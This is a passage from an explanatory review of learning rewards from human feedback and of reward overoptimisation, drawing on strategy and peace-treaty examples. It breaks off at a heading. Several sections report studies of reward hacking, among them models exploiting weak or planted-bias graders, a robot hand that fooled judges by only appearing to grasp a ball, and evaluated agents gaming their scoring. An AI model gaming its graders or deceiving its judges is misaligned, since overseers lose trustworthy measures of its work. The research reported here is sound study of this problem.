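Rewards of 2 and 1 give a 73% probability that the person picks the first clip, and rewards of 4 and 1 give 95%. The program minimises −log of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. With rewards of 2 and 1, this loss is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second, so a surprising choice changes the rewards more. AlphaZero's Elo ratings use the same formula, with players in place of clips.

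If the person can't compare two clips, the program discards the pair. The data therefore doesn't show which clips people found incomparable, and the reward model still scores them on a single scale.

The reward model also makes grading automatic again. Christiano and colleagues asked people to judge less than 1% of what their agents did, and the reward model graded the rest. They estimated that five hours of comparisons for an Atari game would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

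### A backflip that nobody defined

In most of the experiments, the team hid a task's known score from the agent. This is close to the controlled comparison that would test the weak claim about win conditions, because the game and the simulator stay the same. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents that received the true reward.

Results varied more across seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons for each game. In a driving game, the agent did better than one trained on the score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. In *Q\*bert*, it never got past the first level, possibly because the short clips were hard to judge. The people who compared the clips had read a description of each task, so they still had the score in mind, although the agent was not trained on it.

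The backflip was a stronger test, because no score for it existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to flip, land upright and flip again from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. With similar amounts of feedback, another robot learned to run on one leg, and a driving agent learned to stay level with the other cars. These results show that an agent can learn a goal without anyone first writing it down as a formula.

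*Preference Transformer* (2023) later trained an agent to do a double backflip from 300 comparisons. The reward model took earlier steps into account, since the reward for a rotation depends on how many the agent has already completed. An agent trained with a Markov reward failed to learn the trick.

The comparisons have to continue during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start, one agent learned to avoid losing points at *Pong* but not to score any, which led to very long rallies. The reward model had learned only from unskilled early play, so its reward estimates were unreliable for better play.

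### From robots to language models

OpenAI applied the method to its language model GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Forty contractors wrote examples of good answers, which the model learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to produce answers with higher predicted rewards.

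People preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred it about as often as those who had. But Ouyang and colleagues described what the model had learned as the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and OpenAI's own researchers.

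Training of this kind usually maximises the predicted reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those it learned from. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the fact that the best policy for this objective has a simple form. If π₀ is the original model and β is the weight of the penalty, the best policy π gives each answer y a probability proportional to π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

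r(y) = β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + constant

The constant is the same for all answers to one request, so it cancels out of the Bradley–Terry formula. Training can therefore adjust the language model directly until its probabilities predict people's choices. Suppose β is 0.5, and training has doubled one answer's probability and halved another's. The implied rewards differ by 0.5 × log 4, or 0.69, so the model predicts that 67% of people prefer the first answer.

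Direct preference optimisation needs no separate reward model. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it worked at least as well as the longer procedure. In its basic form, it learns from a fixed set of comparisons, without trial and error. That may be enough to improve a summary, but a strategic learner often has to discover moves that nobody has recorded.

### AI judges and rubrics

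Developers increasingly let AI models judge answers. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model first writes a checklist of 7 to 20 weighted criteria for each question. In one version, a second model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the combined weight of those criteria divided by the total weight. Suppose a medical answer names the right drug (weight 1.0), gives the dose (0.7) and avoids a dangerous error (0.9), but omits a helpful detail (0.3). Its reward is 2.6/2.9, or 0.90. In the version that worked best, the second model reads the checklist and gives the answer one overall score.

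Gunjal and colleagues compared sources of reward on a set of medical questions for which physicians had written the test criteria:

| Source of the training reward | Test score |
|---|---|
| Judge's score from 1 to 10, no checklist | 23.9% |
| Checklist written by a model alone | 32.0% |
| Checklist written by people | 34.8% |
| Checklist written by a model that saw a reference answer | 35.9% |

Human expertise still helped, but it could come from the reference answers instead of the checklists. The same AI model was the judge in both training and testing, so some of the improvement may reflect that model's biases.

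The approach has since become more automated. In *MatrixReward* (2026), one model writes the criteria, another applies them and a third learns from the result. *Judging the Judges* (2026) trains on the scores of a panel because a single judge is not very dependable. It cites studies in which a judge's verdict depended on the order and length of the answers and varied between runs.

Human judgements remain underneath much of this work. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) derives its criteria from pairs that people have already compared, and checks that each set of criteria supports the original choice. The judge in *EnGRICH* (2026) learned from 60,000 comparisons, of which 12,000 came with critiques written by people. (Learners can exploit the gaps in a rubric, as they can exploit any imperfect reward.)

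### Inferring aims from behaviour

People's behaviour also reveals what they want. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward someone was trying to maximise from a record of their behaviour. It could in principle learn from historical records, without asking people to make comparisons.

Many rewards fit the same behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives some simple reasons. A constant reward fits any behaviour, because every action is then optimal. Doubling all rewards leaves the best behaviour unchanged. The situation also may not have forced the person to choose between the things they care about.

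Suppose an army besieges a town instead of storming it. Its commander may want to spare soldiers, civilians or ammunition, and each aim explains the siege equally well. Seeing what the commander does after the civilians leave or more ammunition arrives would narrow the possibilities.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much ambiguity about the reward remains even with unlimited data. Comparisons also leave ambiguity, since two rewards can rank all behaviour identically. The ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same decision in the new task. For example, a program can continue the siege without information about why the commander chose it, but it needs that information to negotiate a surrender.

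Observing more situations is no longer enough if the person might be making mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), a planner p is whatever turns a person's reward R into their behaviour, p(R). It includes all their biases and errors. For any planner there is an opposite one, −p, which treats every reward as its negative. Then

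(−p)(−R) = p(R)

so the opposite planner with the opposite reward produces exactly the same behaviour. A general who loses a battle may have wanted to win and planned badly, or wanted to lose and planned well.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists often do, doesn't help here. The reversed explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, and an even simpler explanation is that the general has no preferences and just follows a fixed list of actions. To rule these out, a program needs assumptions about how people err, which it can't learn from behaviour alone. People evidently share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about who is being irrational.

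Researchers often assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose the better option but make more mistakes when the options are close. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard method of inverse reinforcement learning that makes the probability of a course of action proportional to the exponential of its reward. The Bradley–Terry model makes the same assumption about people who compare clips. If people consistently favour longer answers out of habit, the reward model will reward length. Gunjal and colleagues list length among the superficial features that reward models pick up.

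### Agents that ask

An agent could also account for its uncertainty about the objective when it acts. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalises this as a game between a person and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on the state, the person's action, the robot's action and a parameter θ that describes what the person wants. Only the person knows θ, so the robot starts with a probability for each possible value and updates these probabilities as it watches the person act.

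Because the person and the robot share the reward, both gain when the person teaches and the robot learns. In one example, a person makes two items, and a robot then makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The true value of θ is 0.49, but the robot initially considers all values between 0 and 1 equally likely.

If the person ignores the robot, the best choice is to make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that θ is below 0.5, probably well below, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one item of each kind, worth 1, a robot that treats the choice as teaching can infer that the two kinds are almost equally valuable and make 50 of each, worth 50. Teaching lowers the value of the person's choice by 0.02 and raises the value of the robot's by 4.1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that acting as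 if the robot were absent is not, in general, the best way to teach it.

An agent can use the same reasoning to decide when to ask a question. Suppose an assistant is 60% sure which of two bridges an officer wants repaired. Repairing the right one is worth 10, repairing the wrong one is worth −10, and asking a question subtracts 1. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, while asking first is worth 10 − 1 = 9. The assistant should act without asking only if it is at least 95% sure. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies this kind of calculation to conversations, where the drawbacks include the time the user spends reading and answering.

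For years, researchers had solved only tiny assistance games. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one in Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person who can see the plan of a house starts building it, and an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help. The reward is +1 for each correct block and −1 for each wrong one. A standard algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong.

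Laidlaw and colleagues therefore adapted AlphaZero. Their network predicts the hidden plan and the person's next actions, and a search procedure uses these predictions to choose the assistant's moves. With a simulated person, the assistant built about a quarter of the house, and the number of actions the person took fell from 245 to 179. When a wall was too high and a person removed one block, the assistant removed the other extra blocks. Participants in a study rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

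AlphaZero's method can therefore work when the agent isn't given the objective, which weakens the claim that it needs a known win condition. But the training program had the objective, because it drew each house from a collection of plans and scored every block exactly. The method also assumes that θ exists and stays the same throughout the game. That assumption fails for a government that hasn't decided what it wants from a war, or whose aims the assistant can influence.

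### When the judges disagree

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered only one person and left groups with competing objectives for later work. Reward models usually learn from many people, so they have to combine conflicting judgements.

Suppose raters compare three peace settlements. 60% of them rank the settlements A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. Each cell shows how many prefer the settlement in that row to the one in that column:

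| | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

If the raters compare all pairs equally often, a Bradley–Terry model gives A a reward of 1.24, B a reward of 1.55 and C a reward of 0, so an agent trained on these rewards chooses B. The model predicts that 42% of raters prefer A to B, although 60% do. If C is removed, A comes first, even though no rater has changed their mind about A and B, and no rater prefers C to B.

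*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that this happens in general. Standard preference learning ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average success against the others. It does so because the best-fitting rewards make each option's predicted average success equal to its actual one, and an option with a higher reward always has a higher predicted average.

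A mediator might well prefer B, since every rater puts it first or second, while 40% put A last. The problem is that the result depends on which alternatives the designers include and, as *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, on which pairs they show to the raters.

Raters can also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who favour A pretend to rank the settlements A, C, B, the average for B drops to 40% and A wins with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn of this incentive, which would be strong in a dispute over war aims.

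Comparisons also omit how much people care. In an example from the same paper, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users are too rich to need a grant for low-income families. Suppose information about the grant is a 1-point inconvenience to 80% of users and is worth 50 points to the other 20%. Its average value is 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 1 = 9.2, but 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, however many it receives. They acknowledge that giving more weight to strong feelings could hand decisions to the people with the most extreme views.

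Other learning rules produce different winners. Nash learning looks for a policy that no alternative beats in more than half of comparisons, and *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) equates it with an older voting rule called maximal lotteries. Nash learning would choose A, which beats both other settlements. If each settlement lost to one of the others, it would choose among them at random. That may be acceptable for a chatbot's answers, but hardly for a treaty that the parties sign once.

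*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the standard method can contradict a preference that every rater shares. Some ways of reweighting the training loss prevent this. But Arrow's theorem, a result about voting, implies that no rule can have every desirable property. *Differential Voting* (2026) therefore proposes that designers choose the voting rule openly and build it into the training loss, instead of getting the Borda count by default.

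### Keeping disagreement visible

Designers can also avoid reducing the judgements to one number too early. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each option a range of scores. The range stays wide when people disagree, even with unlimited data.

They tested it on comparisons of chatbot answers. Some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, and the reward model wasn't given the instruction each rater had followed. This hidden conflict could be detected because the answers' average scores explained only 53% of the variation in the learned scores, compared with 89% when all the raters had judged helpfulness and 77% when all had judged harmlessness.

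The ranges also helped with prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25% of the time. For a model that scored each answer by the bottom of its range, this fell to 13%, though its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. Such caution suits a chatbot that can decline a request. But in peace talks, where somebody objects to almost every proposal, the same caution might favour whichever option provokes the least argument, including doing nothing.

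If designers know which group each rater belongs to, they can train a separate reward model for each group and treat the results as a vector reward. They can then see how a policy affects each group, although somebody still has to decide how much weight each group gets. *Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) draws up criteria from the viewpoints of several roles, because a single evaluator may overlook some criteria, but then merges them into one score instead of keeping a vector reward.

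### Verdicts on what judges can see

A reward model trained on comparisons summarises what particular judges thought of the cases they saw. Anyone can assess a backflip in two seconds, so for that task the model is nearly as good as a definition of a backflip. Laidlaw and colleagues note that people can be fooled into approving unhelpful answers, which rewards the model being trained for deceiving them. Even honest judges can assess only consequences that have already appeared or that they can foresee.

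If raters had to wait twenty years to judge each peace settlement, even 700 comparisons would require up to 1,400 settlements. They could compare historical treaties instead, but there are few of them, the circumstances differ and historians disagree about which ones succeeded. The practical alternative is to show experts two draft treaties and ask which looks better. The reward model would then learn what makes a treaty convincing when experts read it, and an agent trained on that reward would learn to write convincing treaties. Whether those treaties also kept the peace would depend on the experts' foresight, which the comparisons don't measure.

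## Gains and failures when an imperfect objective is optimised

Experts probably prefer convincing treaties partly because those treaties are better, so an agent that learned to convince experts would write better treaties at first. Later, its gains in predicted approval might come more from pleasing the experts and less from writing treaties that keep the peace. The experts' predicted approval is a proxy, a stand-in for the real objective. Reward hacking means raising the proxy without achieving what it was meant to measure. Experiments since 2022 have measured both the early gains and the later losses.

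### Why optimisation finds a proxy's errors

Suppose a program writes 100 draft treaties and a reward model scores them. Each score is the draft's true quality plus an error. The top-scoring draft is probably good, but its score is probably also too high, because an error that raises a draft's score helps it reach the top. With 10,000 drafts, the top draft's error would tend to be larger.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out the size of this effect. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and zero on average, a draft with a proxy score of x has an expected true quality of

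x · Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the two variances are equal, a draft that scores 2 is worth 1 on average, and a draft that scores 4 is worth 2. The proxy exaggerates, but a higher score still means a better draft. Random error of this kind therefore can't explain why true quality sometimes falls during training.

For that to happen, the errors must grow as the agent moves away from the examples the reward model learned from. Suppose longer answers were always better in those examples. The reward model learns to reward length, and the agent then writes answers far longer than any in the examples, past the point where extra length helps. Gao and colleagues had seen this happen in other experiments. Similarly, a reward model trained on campaigns in which the side that took more ground always did better might keep rewarding an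 advance after the army had outrun its supplies.

### How true quality rises and falls

Gao and colleagues needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against one of the small reward models and tracked how the large one scored the results.

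They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the program generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In both cases they measured how far the new policy π had moved from the original one, π₀, by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of log[π(y)/π₀(y)] over the answers y that the new policy gives, and it is 0 if the policies are identical. If d is the square root of the divergence and the true score starts at 0, the curves are

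- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α reflects the initial gain, and β reflects how quickly errors overtake it. Gao and colleagues fitted both coefficients to the data separately for each method.

For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25:

| Answers generated (n) | Distance (d) | True score of the answer kept |
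|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 147 | 2 | 1 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Choosing the answer the proxy scores highest works best with 147 answers to choose from, but with 24 million it is no better than taking the first answer. Gao and colleagues chose their formula for this effect after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

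Larger reward models had a smaller β, so a policy could be optimised against them for longer before its true score fell. More data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A language model five times as large gained less from training, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance from the original policy. The usual precaution, a penalty for moving away from the original policy, had the same effect as stopping early. It did not raise the true score at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

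Direct preference optimisation also has this problem, although it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods of this kind. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. The comparisons are only a sample of what people want, so a policy can overfit them directly.

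### When the grader or the checklist is wrong

An AI grader can award an undeserved point because it misapplies the rubric or because the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two problems separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with either a weak or a strong grader. A panel of three leading AI models not used in training checked the results. The weak grader agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong grader agreed on 92% of both.

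Every 25 training steps, the team calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria for which the model had just started to receive credit were rejected by all three panel members. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so most of the apparent progress late in training was false. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upwards. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak grader in the same way.

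The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the kinds of error were much the same. Either grader might accept an answer that met only half of a two-part requirement, give credit for a claim that the answer only implied, or accept a related idea in place of the right one. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak grader did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong grader kept improving.

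Even the strong grader could not make up for what the checklists left out. When the panel judged medical answers by the checklist, it preferred the trained model to the original on 86% of questions, but without a checklist it preferred the original on 78%. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the checklists' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content.

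Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that this imbalance caused the decline, but their evidence is only correlational. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. A checklist for treaties could give points for clauses on refugees, borders and inspections, but have no entry for a timetable that gives one side a reason to attack before the inspectors arrive. HealthBench may have the same problem, since about three quarters of its weight is for content that is present. This makes the strong grader's continued progress on that test less reassuring.

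### Planted biases

In practice, nobody knows an answer's true quality or all of a grader's biases, so it is hard to tell when reward hacking starts. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added known biases to the training reward. It was an ordinary grader's score plus a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a certain feature, such as particular words, a blessing, a fixed format or praise of itself. A poor answer that the grader scored at 0.3 could earn 0.8 if it included self-praise, more than a better answer that scored 0.6 without the feature.

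The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two sets of tasks, one about following instructions and one about health, with one bias at a time. In six of the eight combinations of task set and bias, the model learned to exploit the bias, and its total reward kept rising while the ordinary score stalled or fell. In the other two, it never exploited the bias, possibly because it so rarely produced the rewarded feature by chance.

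Hacking began between steps 68 and 478. It tended to begin sooner when the feature had already been more common in good answers than in bad ones. Self-praise had been more common in bad answers, and the model took at least 460 steps to exploit it on both sets of tasks. If this pattern holds for natural biases, agents will first find the biases towards features most associated with good answers, which are probably also the hardest for a designer to notice.

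The harm depended on which bias was planted. On HealthBench, the original model scored 42.8, and training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4. Training with a bonus for certain words raised it only to 44.4, less than half the gain. Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1, well below the original score.

Wang, Hao and colleagues also built an AI agent that looks for hacking by comparing answers from early and late in training. Without access to the separate scores, it found the onset of hacking in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. Monitors that examined each step in isolation missed three of the six. The researchers did not test what to do after detecting hacking. Stopping training at the onset would keep the gains made so far but would not allow further progress.

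### What the remedies recover

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Rubric Dropout*. At each training step, their program ignores a random 30% or 50% of a question's criteria. It scores all answers to that question on the same remaining criteria, so their scores are still comparable. A trick that satisfies only one criterion then adds nothing to the score on many steps, while an answer that is better in most respects usually still scores higher.

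The training used a cheap grader, and every 20 steps a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much assessed the model on questions from a different source. When the program used every criterion, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap grader's score climbed to 72%. Leniency alone would have inflated the cheap grader's scores throughout, but it would not have made the two curves move in opposite directions.

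The next table compares dropout with the stronger grader that Mahmoud and colleagues used. For the stronger grader, it shows how far overall quality fell between the start and end of training, on a seven-point scale. For dropout, it shows how far the model's average score over steps 400 to 600 fell below its best score, in percentage points.

| Remedy | Subject | Loss without it | Loss with it |
|---|---|---|---|
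| Stronger grader | Medicine | 2.26 | 0.95 |
| Stronger grader | Science | 1.65 | 0.31 |
| Ignoring half the criteria | Medicine | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Ignoring half the criteria | Science | 17.1 | 12.4 |

Dropout hardly changed the best score that a model reached, but it slowed the decline afterwards without stopping it. On science questions, the 8-billion-parameter model had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout and 16.4 points with it. The benefit was less consistent in smaller models, and in one case ignoring half the criteria made no difference. Ignoring 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than using the full checklist, and so did giving extra weight to the criteria that best separated good answers from bad.

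Dropout works less well when criteria are near-duplicates, because a trick that satisfies one often satisfies the other. If the program independently drops each of two such criteria half the time, it drops both on only a quarter of the steps. Dropping similar criteria together improved the results further. But no version of dropout can penalise a fault that the checklist doesn't cover, because over many steps the agent still trains on the same checklist.

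### Learning the wrong goal from a correct reward

An agent can also learn the wrong goal when all its rewards are correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. The agent still cleared the obstacles on the way, so it had kept its skills but used them for a goal other than the coin.

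This failure, goal misgeneralisation, differs from reward hacking because the reward contained no error to exploit. Reaching the coin and going to the right-hand end earned the same reward in every training level. A more accurate judge would have given the same scores, and more training on those levels could not have helped distinguish the two goals.

The agent must train in situations where the two goals lead to different behaviour, and a few may not be enough. Suppose the coin is elsewhere in 1% of levels. An agent that always runs right, and always misses the coin in those levels, loses only 0.01 in average reward, so training may do little to correct it. But its regret in each of those levels is 1, the maximum, so a method that selects levels by regret would concentrate on them.

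*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) developed this idea by proving that an agent with close to the highest average reward can still have the wrong goal, whereas one with close to the lowest possible worst-case regret cannot. In grid worlds, agents trained on random levels learned wrong goals. Methods that selected levels by regret were more robust, but they did not always find the policy predicted by the theory.

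Selection by regret works only if the designers' simulator can produce the revealing situations and score them correctly. Suppose that in every simulated war, the side that held its capital also got the better peace. An agent trained on those wars might defend a capital whatever the consequences, and its training record would not distinguish it from an agent that pursued a good peace.

Doing the task and satisfying whoever scores it are another pair of goals that earn the same reward as long as the scoring is right. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation seemed to be driven mainly by learning how the evaluators scored it.

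### Progress on open-ended and hard-to-score tasks

Despite these failures, AI models have improved quickly. METR usually measures this by time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested, and they were also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

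On those tasks, though, the models started from a lower level. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design a new evaluation of AI models, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Models can improve on such tasks and still be weak at them, since a score can rise for some time before it reaches a useful level.

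*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models can choose good experiments. It used eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data, each with a score to maximise but no known solution. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second, fixed model wrote and ran the code, so programming skill did not affect the comparison. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two to a problem, with up to 40 hours on one processor. The best human attempt at each problem was the standard for comparison.

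If an expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of computing time, doubled relative to the experts only every 14.6 months.

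Jaffe and Sherburn took precautions against reward hacking. The model saw its score on one dataset, while its official result came from another. An AI auditor also searched every run for rule-breaking, and people confirmed any it found. It found none in the official entries of the current leading models. The result is good evidence of skill at open-ended search, since the models had to discover how to succeed. It is weaker evidence about unclear objectives, because the designers deliberately chose problems with quick feedback and easily verified answers, so the models always had a score to measure their success.

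There is no such number for deciding which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research, and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. They kept only 92 pairs, on which the researchers had strong and largely shared opinions. They estimate that another researcher would agree with 77% of the verdicts. Claude Fable 5 agreed with 60%, where guessing would give 50%. A reward based on its choices would be a weak signal for training a research planner, with many errors that the planner could exploit.

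These evaluations can't show how much of the progress came from learned rewards. Training for the tested models combined imitation, problems with checkable answers and learned rewards, and nobody compared models that differed in only one of these. Skill gained on checkable problems may also carry over to other work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that recent progress sped up mainly in mathematics and programming, where a program can verify the answer. This is some reason to credit checkable rewards with much of the speed-up.

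The best evidence for learned rewards comes from smaller, controlled experiments. People who had supplied none of InstructGPT's training data liked its answers. In the study of planted biases, training with the ordinary grader raised the HealthBench score by 4.6 points. In the dropout experiments, the stronger judge's score rose for a couple of hundred steps before it fell. Training with an imperfect judge can therefore really improve an agent, up to a point, without a fixed rule for success.

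### Whether updating the judge is enough

Part of the damage comes from flaws in current reward models and graders. A larger reward model delays the decline, and a stronger grader prevents most of the false credits. But part of the damage would remain with any fixed proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) that if an agent can adopt any policy, including random mixtures, some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. The only exceptions are when the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

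For example, suppose the proxy is ground gained and the true reward is ground gained minus soldiers lost. An extra attack that gains one unit of ground and loses two soldiers raises the proxy by 1 and lowers the true reward by 1. The theorem guarantees that such a change exists, but not that training will find it. An agent that makes only small improvements may never find it, while one that searches harder is more likely to. AlphaZero did not face this risk, however hard it searched, because its training objective was the true objective, the result of the game.

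Designers can also replace the judge as the agent improves. Gao and colleagues extended their reinforcement learning formula to training in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each:

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the true score with a single reward model peaks at 1.4 when d is 2.7 and falls back to 0 when d is 7.4. With four reward models used in succession, the true score when d is 7.4 is 5.1, and the peak is four times as high and four times as far from the start. Each new reward model extends the improvement, so training can continue as long as new and equally good ones keep arriving. Gao and colleagues derived this from simplifying assumptions and did not test it. The J-Zero results are consistent with it, since that method also retrained its judge and kept improving for longer than its rivals.

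New judgements correct only the errors that the people or models making them can detect. Gao and colleagues could not study this limit, because they treated their large reward model's scores as correct by definition. They mention a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. If the same people watched new clips from the same angle, they would approve of the trick again, and a retrained reward model would keep rewarding it. Adding a second camera angle would help more than collecting many more comparisons from the first. Gao and colleagues also warn that agents capable of deliberately manipulating their judges might not follow these curves.

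In war and politics, it can take decades to learn whether a decision was good, so a designer might instead update the judge every month according to whether the latest ceasefires have held. But a month of calm is only a proxy for peace, and an agent trained on it might learn to secure that month through concessions that lead to war again within a year.

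## Strategic play when victory is disputed

In war and politics, people dispute the aim and opponents adapt to whatever the planner does. For example, an enemy who learned that a planner was aiming for a month of calm could hold its fire for that month while it rearmed. Most experiments with imperfect objectives have had no such enemy. Disputed aims and adaptive opponents may make strategy a task that only people can do, but many strategic advantages are useful whatever the aim turns out to be.

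### Prediction and judgement

In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction fills in missing information, such as the chance that shelling a bridge will cut the enemy's supplies or kill civilians. Judgement determines how much each result matters. Machine learning has made prediction cheaper, and when a good gets cheaper, demand rises for the goods used with it, as cheaper bread raises demand for butter. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect AI to make human judgement more valuable in war.

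In their view, how much machines can take over depends on the data available and the difficulty of the judgement:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear aims | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| Difficult judgement | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

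A machine can apply one human judgement to many cases if people can say in advance what to do in each situation; otherwise, each new prediction needs a new judgement. Goldfarb and Lindsay regard setting objectives and limits as the supreme act of judgement, and think AI is of little help with it because these choices depend on political preferences and moral values.

If a program becomes good at solving one problem, a clever enemy will change the problem. The enemy may also attack the judgement behind the program, for example by spreading disinformation or dividing an alliance. Goldfarb and Lindsay warn that such wars could drag on with ambiguous results.

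Their argument about who must choose the ends is convincing, but it doesn't show that a program can't learn the means. The line between prediction and judgement has also moved since 2020, because a reward model predicts people's judgements. Its predictions are reliable only for cases similar to those people have already judged, and a new war may raise questions nobody has considered. Strategy also combines difficult judgement with sparse data, so either could explain why a program fails at it.

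### Changing objectives and scarce trials

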